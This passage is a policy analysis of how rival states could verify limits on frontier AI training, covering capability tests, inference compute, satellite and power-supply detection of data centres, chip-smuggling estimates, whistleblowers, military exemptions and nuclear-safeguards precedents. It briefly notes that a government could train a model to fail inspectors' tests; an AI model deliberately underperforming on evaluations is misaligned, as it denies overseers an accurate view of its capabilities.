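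There is no natural place to set those limits. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A ten-point rise on a test might reflect a small improvement or a large one. A treaty could manage without such a scale, since a rule against models that can do a particular dangerous task needs only a pass mark, but it would still need tests that are hard enough for current models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, warns that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models.

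On a classified network, access is a bigger obstacle than the choice of test. Scher and Thiergart say that testers must be sure they have the right model, that the test is secure for both sides, and that it measures what it should. A government could easily present an older or weaker version, or train the real one to fail. To rule this out, the checking state would need proof that the weights under test were the weights in use. The test could also reveal sensitive information. If it showed a rival that the model was very good at breaking into one kind of radar system, the rival would know which system to fix.

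### More compute for each answer

A finished model can still improve its answers by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. None of this counts towards a ceiling on training.

Suppose an analyst has the 100-billion-parameter model make 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, using 100,000 tokens each time. That takes 2 × 10^19 operations, or about 14 hours on one of the chips above. A million such problems would take 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to keep about 6,400 chips busy for 90 days, without changing the model's training total.

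Extra attempts help most when a computer can tell which one succeeded. A military could test 1,000 attempts at software that breaks into a system, throw away 999 failures and keep the one that worked. Extra attempts help less with predicting what a foreign leader intends to do, because nobody can immediately check the answer. A rule that limits only training would therefore be weakest for some of the abilities rivals fear most, including cyberattacks.

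This also complicates a capability ceiling. Ho and colleagues caution that test scores often depend heavily on how much inference compute the model has and on the software around it. If inspectors allowed the model one attempt and the military later allowed it a thousand, a passing result would be weak evidence about the system in use. The agreement would have to specify how much compute the model gets during the test, preferably at least as much as the military could give it. Inspectors could set that amount only if they knew roughly how many chips the military had, so a capability ceiling would still require some accounting for compute.

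### Limits on automated research

Test scores are a poor way to tell whether AI systems have taken over AI research, because other things also speed up progress. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024 and links it roughly to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause.

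The cause of a more recent acceleration is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, whose models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. METR's explanation deserves more weight because it had inside information that nostalgebraist lacked, but someone with only the public scores couldn't decide between the two.

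Anthropic gave METR inside access and wanted the assessment to succeed, but it still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A military would have stronger reasons than Anthropic did to withhold evidence from a rival's inspectors.

An automatic alarm based on test scores would not solve the problem. Ho and colleagues tried one on simulated data, and it usually took two to three months to detect a doubling in the rate of progress. On average, it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. The alarm would be even less useful for a classified project, which would keep its scores secret.

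Inspectors could watch how the project uses its chips instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its compute. The division of compute is probably the easiest to check from outside, because it leaves records on the machines.

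*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload and limit the share of compute that goes to research on making models more capable. In the paper's example, this share falls from 66% to 20%. The log would include the user, model and data for each job, details that an intelligence agency could hardly show a rival. The agency might be willing to publish the totals, but the rival would need some way to confirm them.

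States could also dispute the categories. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real research go uncounted. If states applied that principle to a military, fine-tuning a model to read intelligence reports might well use up part of the allowance. A government could probably accept this, because such fine-tuning takes little compute. Large-scale reinforcement learning for cyber operations would be a harder case, since the government could call it mission support while its rival called it frontier development.

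Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be good enough to slow an industry down. But if a country had a million chips like those above, 6% would be 60,000, almost twice as many as it would need to train a 10^26 model in 90 days.

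## What can a rival learn without permission?

A government can learn about a rival's data centres without an inspection agreement by buying satellite photographs, studying trade statistics, reading procurement notices and recruiting spies. Arms-control specialists use the term "national technical means" for monitoring that doesn't need the observed state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to AI and includes whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as well as satellites. It adds that states could agree not to obstruct one another's monitoring, as the nuclear powers did in the START treaties.

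These methods are good at finding large buildings and fairly good at estimating how many chips are inside, but poor at determining what the chips are doing.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI's public map of AI data centres shows how much outsiders can find. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites in November 2025, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, the map covered an estimated 46% of that compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

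But the researchers usually hear about a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database before they look for it in the images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county, found freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. Nobody would announce a secret site, so the 46% probably overstates how well the same methods would work against a government that was hiding something. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept communications, which would partly make up for the lack of public information.

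Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Cooling matters most because, as Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it is a useful clue to how much power a site consumes. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate each one's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and calculate

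IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

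Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, but it noticed and corrected the error. Epoch tuned its model on sites where it had other evidence for comparison, so the model may do worse on a military building with an unfamiliar design and no public permits.

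To estimate computing capacity from power, analysts also have to know or guess which chips the building contains. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, assuming the site uses Huawei's own chips. The same power could run roughly 140,000 H100s. If a building were full of smuggled American chips, an analyst who assumed they were domestic could therefore miss a large part of its capacity.

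The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, published *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a close study of two sites by an analyst who had also worked on Epoch's map. Its clearest success is catching a company's exaggeration. Khazna, which is building a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A photograph from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

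The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Local officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. The photographs could show whether xAI complied because the rule limited large outdoor objects, but they could not do the same for a ceiling on training compute, which limits what happens inside the chips. Even the site's total power was hard to determine, since estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

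FAS concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking the construction of data centres than for finding them or watching them operate. Images taken before the roof goes on can show how the builders plan to arrange the racks of computers. Once the roof is on, little visibly changes. Analysts can still sometimes tell that a building is running. Epoch AI judged that one at Horinger was operational in August 2026, partly because its cooling fans showed traces of motion. Thermal satellites may do this better. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish features 3.5 metres across by their heat, though heat doesn't show what the chips are computing.

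### Small sites and the power supply

Data centres get much harder to detect below about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The sample was small, but cooling needs also suggest that smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

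This is uncomfortably close to the size needed for a large training run. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 of the chips assumed earlier. At 1.2 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and the cooling, they would need about 38 MW, and a satellite should be able to find a site drawing that much power. Spread over a year, the same run would need only about 7,900 chips and 9.5 MW. Seven sites of 5,000 chips each would together have enough chips for the 90-day run, and each would need only 6 MW.

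Epoch's researchers say that sites under 100 MW could add up to significant compute. A 100 MW site could hold about 80,000 H100s. The researchers also warn that Amazon's standard data center design can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, although they expect such designs to become less practical as chips use more power.

A rival can also look for data centres by their power supply. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI, argues that analysts can easily see the transmission lines such a site requires. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants also have visible lines, so the lines alone don't identify a data centre. The draft suggests that inspectors might have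 to visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre, but a rival would need permission for those visits.

A government could also steal a rival's electricity records. Wasil and colleagues think an accurate figure for the energy reaching a site could give a reasonable estimate of how many operations its chips had performed, though perhaps one only precise enough to catch large violations. The analyst would first have to know that the customer was a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, also draw a steady load around the clock.

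### Chip sales, customs records and procurement notices

Sales records account for most of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

Customs records can show where some of the missing chips went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference of more than $3 billion, but the records don't prove it. Tom's Hardware also reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia more than quadrupled in a year, to about $1.9 billion in a single month. Those chips could have been for Malaysian data centres or on their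 way somewhere else.

Procurement records are better than customs data at identifying buyers, but they capture very little of the hardware. The Chinese military's notices show that its units wanted American chips, and university records show purchases. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The chips were worth only $1.7 million, though C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Customs data can reveal billions of dollars of hardware, but without naming the user.

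### How much hardware escapes the books

The best measure of what these records miss comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all AI compute in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of it.

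The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and news investigations, left legitimate supply chains. The researchers reduce this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increase it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, then adds chips that buyers imported without a dealer, which gives about 700,000.

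The two results are reassuringly close, but they aren't fully independent, because some chips may appear in both. The first also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect. The researchers assume 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allow for a range of 10% to 80%.

Even a direct count of processors can be hard. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 processors at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the other 50,000 reached China.

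Beijing may know about chips that are hidden from American customs officers, and most of those chips may be doing ordinary commercial work. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them all, but the United States couldn't tell whether the declaration was complete. The gap between the low and high estimates is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly 40 times the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

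Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* argues that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the largest American ones. That helps in judging who is ahead, but an agreement with a fixed ceiling would need a far more accurate count. Estimates of China's total are similarly imprecise. Federal Reserve staff (2026), for example, treat the known capacity of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

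### Tracking chips instead of buildings

In their MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. They doubt that anyone could reliably find a cluster of 5,000 chips, which uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and they expect many such clusters to be able to train a model together.

Scher and Thiergart also argue for counting chips rather than data centres. When they wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power that data centres used. A rule requiring states to reveal every medium-sized data centre would therefore expose many with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Chips are more closely tied to the activity that an agreement would limit, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. They also advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities,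 where verification would be much harder.

This is persuasive for chips that nobody has made yet, but somebody would first have to find the millions already in use. Chip tracking also needs more cooperation than satellite photography does. The United States can demand records from Nvidia but not from Huawei, and China can't easily audit Nvidia or the American cloud companies. So the two sides would start with very different knowledge of each other's chips unless they agreed to share it.

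Splitting the work into very small pieces also creates problems for a state trying to hide it. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that this left a loophole, since a state could link thousands of smaller groups of chips over the internet. MIRI now proposes to limit the memory in each group as well as its speed. According to its simulations, this would nearly double the cost of a secret training run and require five times as many sites.

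The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret. That seems right, but a government that could run seven sites of 5,000 chips each would have little reason to spread its chips so widely. The seven sites would also break the proposed treaty, but far fewer people would know about them. MIRI's confidence also depends partly on inspections and on the parties having located most existing chips at the start, and a rival can't arrange either of these alone.

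### What people can reveal

Insiders can supply the information that is hardest to get from outside. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government was still checking the report when Fortune published. If the report is accurate, it reveals who was using the data centre, why, and where the finished models were going, none of which a satellite photograph would have shown.

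Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would also monitor where AI researchers work. If a group of specialists left their jobs and stopped publishing, a rival might suspect a secret project, but it wouldn't learn where the project was. The specialists might instead have moved to a company that discourages publication.

Whistleblowers have a good record in other fields. Wasil and colleagues describe how the American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million. But they were reporting a company to their own government, which had promised to protect them. Someone who told Beijing what an American classified cluster was doing, or told Washington about a Chinese one, would risk prosecution for espionage. An agreement could promise whistleblowers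 safety, as MIRI's draft does, but the government they had embarrassed would have to keep that promise.

A well-placed spy doesn't depend on such promises and could in principle learn what a cluster is training and how far the work has got. But a government often can't publish what a spy tells it without exposing the spy, so it may know that its rival is cheating and be unable to persuade anyone else. The spy might also be mistaken, or the rival might have planted the story.

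### A secret military site and a shared commercial one

A state could build a secret data centre on an army base, or it could do classified work in a cloud company's publicly known building. The outside evidence would differ sharply between the two.

| Evidence | New secret military site | Known commercial site that adds classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction and cooling equipment suggest a data centre of a certain size | The building may look the same as before |
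| Power supply | A large new load appears where there was none | The load may hardly change |
| Chip records | Purchases with no declared user raise questions | The owner bought the chips openly |
| Procurement notices | A notice may link the site to a military unit | A contract may reveal the customer, but seldom how many chips it uses |
| Insiders | They can identify the work | They can identify the work and its share of the chips |

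Outside evidence helps more with the army base. If the two states had agreed to declare every large data centre, an undeclared one would be a violation no matter what its chips were doing. The checking state would only have to show that the centre existed and was large enough to count.

It can be difficult to tell from outside whether a site houses a large AI data centre. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, speculates that an enormous Chinese military complex near Beijing could conceal one. Webster concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but says a covert programme would try to hide such evidence. By that reasoning, no photograph of the complex could rule out a covert programme. A rival would need evidence that the complex has the power and cooling for a large cluster before treating the idea as more than a guess.

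A rival already knows that a commercial data centre exists and how large it is, so the only open question is how it is used. Epoch AI's researchers say that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, they sometimes don't know who uses it or how much of it each customer uses. Epoch's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. The user may even be in another country, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services.

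The largest sites also have so many chips that a forbidden training run could be a small part of their work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Horinger at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would occupy less than 3% of them. Epoch's power estimates are often wrong by much more than 3%, so a rival couldn't detect the run by noticing that the site seemed to be doing more computing than its declared work required.

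This case is realistic because the Pentagon's rules already allow classified and ordinary work in the same building. A rival would have learned more about such an arrangement from the May 2026 press release than from any photograph.

### Would a large secret project come to light?

A new project big enough to pass a 10^26 ceiling would have to hide its chips, power supply, builders and staff at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it used seven sites, each with an independent 20% chance of exposure per year. A rival would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.8^7) of finding at least one site within a year, and about a 96% chance within two years. Finding one site could also help investigators find the other six.

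The most optimistic published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in its proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres and customer records could locate the rest. In a summary of the same plan, Rodriguez and Cox add that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the visible projects. If so, a covert project is unlikely to give a country a decisive lead.

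A covert project could still break a fixed ceiling. The missing 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, nine times the number needed to finish a 10^26 run in 90 days. Reaching 98.5% would also require both governments to open their customer records, so a rival working alone should expect to find less. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain.

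The calculation with seven sites is probably also too optimistic, because the chances of exposure wouldn't be independent. One security service would guard all seven, and if it were good at its job, they might all stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. The sites that matter will also get smaller. If progress is sixfold a year, the 900 chips that would be enough after two years would need only about 1 MW, far below what satellites can reliably detect.

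A rival would probably discover a single new site with 100,000 chips, but might miss several sites of 5,000 chips each. Both judgments assume that the state has to build a secret site. A government with access to a commercial site the size of Colossus 2 could exceed the ceiling using chips its rival had already counted, and the rival would be unlikely to find out unless an insider talked.

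## Would exempting military systems defeat a limit?

Exempting military systems from an agreement on AI limits would let each state move forbidden work to a site that the agreement didn't cover. It would also be the easiest way to reach an agreement, because neither side would have to let inspectors near its secrets and negotiators could concentrate on commercial data centres.

Suppose two states ban training above 10^26 operations and exempt their militaries. A company trains a model to 9.5 × 10^25 operations and gives the weights to its defence ministry, which continues training on its own cluster to a total of 3 × 10^26. Neither has broken the agreement, because the company stayed under the limit and the ministry is exempt. The ministry could also lease the company's cluster, have the company's engineers do the work and call the whole run military.

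Governments have legitimate reasons for wanting exemptions. Inspections can reveal secrets, and commanders don't want to wait for a regulator's permission during a war. Some lawmakers also have no authority over defence. The European Union's treaties, for example, leave national security to each member state. But a rival can't know whether a government that asks for an exemption plans to abuse it.

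The 1963 nuclear test ban exempted underground tests, so the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and continued for more than 25 years. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop either country from developing new warheads. How much an exemption weakens a limit therefore depends on the limit's purpose. A law that protects the public from dangerous commercial AI can exempt the army and still provide most of that protection. An agreement meant to reassure a rival would provide little reassurance if it exempted the army, because the rival fears the army's projects most.

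### Exemptions in today's rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers both modified and unmodified systems, and applies to companies as well as public bodies. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer can't exempt its public chatbot by selling a copy to an army, but a system that only a defence ministry uses is exempt.

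The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature the same year. The convention doesn't cover national defence. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It has no general exemption for models sold to the government, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. Developers may also redact their safety documents to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer could therefore have to publish a safety framework but disclose very little in it about a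 government-only version of its model.

American federal agencies publish annual inventories of how they use AI. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from publishing them, and it doesn't apply to national security systems in other departments. The inventories therefore don't cover the models in the Pentagon's Maven system.

The Trump administration has handled national security AI separately. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes an executive order on AI security from 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum four days later. In a fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House praises the May agreements for putting advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters".

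The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. It covers companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". An auditor checking a company's controls might reasonably ask how it tests the models it builds for the Pentagon. But the commitments are the companies' own, and an auditor without clearance couldn't examine a model on a classified network.

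Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 would probably reach further. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei wants the rules to apply to all frontier AI companies. They include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Unless Congress added an exemption, these rules would presumably still apply if a company trained a version only for the government. The government would then be deciding whether to block training that it had ordered. The rules might not apply if the Pentagon further trained an open model itself.

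In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls on Congress to use the annual defence policy bill to set limits on the Pentagon's AI. This would give the military its own rules, but Congress would check compliance, and Beijing would have to take Congress's word for it.

A state that implemented an international agreement through laws like these would exempt its military by default, so negotiators would have to include the military explicitly.

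### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept monitoring, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards apply to nuclear material in all "peaceful" activities. But the treaty bans only nuclear explosives, so these countries may still use uranium for military purposes such as powering a submarine.

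Paragraph 14 of the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) says the negotiators had submarines in mind. InDepthNews adds that people generally read the paragraph to cover military space vehicles too.

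The procedure works as follows:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It declares that it hasn't promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that it won't use the material in nuclear explosives.
2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances safeguards will stop.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
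4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing and reporting. Its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors therefore know how much uranium has left their control, but not what the navy does with it.

Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, explains that a country without nuclear weapons is barred from using any of its nuclear material for a bomb, but the fuel in its naval reactors may be outside safeguards. On the face of it, the IAEA then can't verify that the country hasn't diverted the fuel to weapons. Some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. If a state cheated, inspectors might not be able to tell until the fuel was due back, perhaps decades later. Paragraph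 14 suspends only the safeguards "provided for in the agreement", so the country and the IAEA could arguably agree on other checks.

The problem was hypothetical for decades. Germany and Japan developed nuclear-powered ships in the 1960s and 1970s, but for civilian purposes (Philippe 2014). By 2014, attention had moved to Brazil's submarine programme and Iran's declared interest in naval reactors.

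Then, in September 2021, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Australia has no nuclear weapons, and the reactors would contain weapons-grade uranium. Two critical documents circulated by the IAEA give different amounts. One says four tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear explosives, and the other says about two tonnes or more, which would be enough for about 80 at the same rate. These figures are the critics', not the agency's. The second document adds that nobody has experience of suspending safeguards in this way. A 2025 panel summary, also circulated by the IAEA, objects that nuclear-armed states would be transferring weapons-grade material outside safeguards.

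AUKUS is probably less dangerous than the number of possible bombs makes it sound. Australia has said that it will receive the reactors as welded units that never need refuelling, and that it won't enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To make a bomb, it would have to cut open a reactor and extract the uranium in a plant it doesn't have. The precedent is more worrying, because a country with its own enrichment plants could later ask for the same treatment, and refusing would be harder once Australia had received it.

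Paragraph 14 is much stricter than the military exclusion in the EU AI Act. The state must give notice, report quantities and return the nuclear material to safeguards when the military use ends. An AI agreement could include all three requirements. But Australia would need a long time to turn a submarine reactor's fuel into a bomb, while operators can switch a cluster from running models to training them by loading different software. The chips could also return to monitoring after a forbidden training run looking exactly as they did before, while the new model's weights stayed on a secret network.

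One proposed fix for paragraph 14 would apply better to AI. *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* recommends that countries without nuclear weapons not use highly enriched uranium in future warships. It also recommends clarifying when safeguards stop and restart, and adding checks to limit how much enriched uranium is outside them. Low-enriched uranium can power a submarine, but a state would have to enrich it further to make a bomb. The AI equivalent would be a limited number of secret chips that could run a model but not train a large one.

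### Military AI in draft agreements

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, does not exempt the military from its training limits. Each government promises not to exceed them and to stop anyone else in its jurisdiction from doing so. The limits are low, at 10^24 operations for a new model and 10^23 for further training of an existing one. A technical body could authorise exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

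The restrictions would affect ordinary military work. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body could examine the training data, including classified data, under supervision. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model used in earlier calculations on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations and would need no approval. Fine-tuning it on about 17 billion tokens would exceed the threshold, so the Pentagon would need written approval from a Chinese inspector as well as an American one.

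The draft does allow for secrecy in how sites are checked. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. In its commentary, MIRI acknowledges that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but says somebody must still verify that they aren't doing dangerous AI work. It also acknowledges that treating sites differently might look unfair and make the agreement less viable.

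If the available methods can't provide enough assurance about a cluster, the operator must switch it off. Read literally, this rule also covers military clusters, and few governments would accept that.

 

The draft's surprise inspections have the opposite weakness. A suspected site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could exempt its military in practice by routinely blocking inspections of its own bases.

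In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assess data centres separately from the AI inside weapons, though a military exemption usually groups them together. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty may have to cover it. On that assumption, they judge that states can't yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort.

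Limits on AI are harder to verify in weapons, partly because almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy defeat it. An inspector who examined a drone to confirm that its AI couldn't fire the gun would also learn how the drone worked. Even then, the owner could install different software after the inspector left.

An agreement could exempt weapons without weakening a scaling threshold much, provided that it covered the data centres where developers train the models. A drone's onboard computer, for example, is far too small to train a frontier model. The exemption would have to apply only to the weapon itself. If a model in a large data centre directed a thousand drones by radio, the agreement should still cover that data centre.

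Harack and colleagues think militaries might eventually be able to prove that they follow rules on data centre computing without revealing anything else, not even where the computers are. If that works, the case for exempting military data centres becomes much weaker. But they conclude that the methods available soon will suit civilian AI better than military AI, so an agreement signed in the next few years would need some other arrangement for classified clusters.

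### Full exemption, no exemption or a capped pool

States could exempt a pool of chips for secret work. Each state would declare how many chips are in its pool and build the pool so that the chips couldn't train a large model. Nuclear testing offers a loose parallel. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty didn't limit the size of underground tests, but the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped them at 150 kilotons.

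| Design | What a rival could check | How a state could cheat or get round it | What the military would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Civilian sites | Move the training to a military site | Nothing |
| No exemption | All large clusters, with lighter checks at sensitive ones | Hide a cluster or obstruct inspectors | Some secrecy at every large site |
| Capped exempt pool | The pool's size and hardware, and all large clusters outside it | Hide extra chips, alter the hardware or use the pool to help training elsewhere | Large-scale training in secret |

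A full exemption would let any state willing to use it exceed a training ceiling. Allowing no exemption would be most reliable if both sides accepted the inspections, but Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that they often wouldn't. With the capped pool, a rival's inspectors would need to see less. They would have to confirm the number of chips and how they were connected, but not what analysts were asking the models.

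A pool of 3,000 of the chips assumed earlier could comfortably serve a million everyday users, since that takes about 1,200. If the same 3,000 chips switched to training, they would need about 2.6 years to reach 10^26 operations, but better algorithms would shorten the time needed to match a given model. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, then after one year the pool could match the best model the ceiling first allowed with about 160 days of training, and after two years with less than a month. The states would have to keep shrinking the pool or rely on the hardware restriction.

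The most obvious restriction is on the connections between chips. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, whereas a small group can handle inference, such as answering questions, by itself. MIRI's draft notes that, with 2025 algorithms, slow cables would effectively limit chips to inference. This may not last, because methods for training one model across distant sites might also tolerate slow links within a pool. Inspectors would also need a trustworthy device to show that nobody had replaced the cables.

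Even a pool that did only inference could help with training elsewhere. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, a quarter of the 8 × 10^24 operations were used to generate the model's attempts. The pool could generate those attempts in secret and send them to a declared site, where the records would show only the remaining 6 × 10^24 operations. A rule could require the declared site to account for the origin of its training data, but inspectors couldn't enter the pool to check that account.

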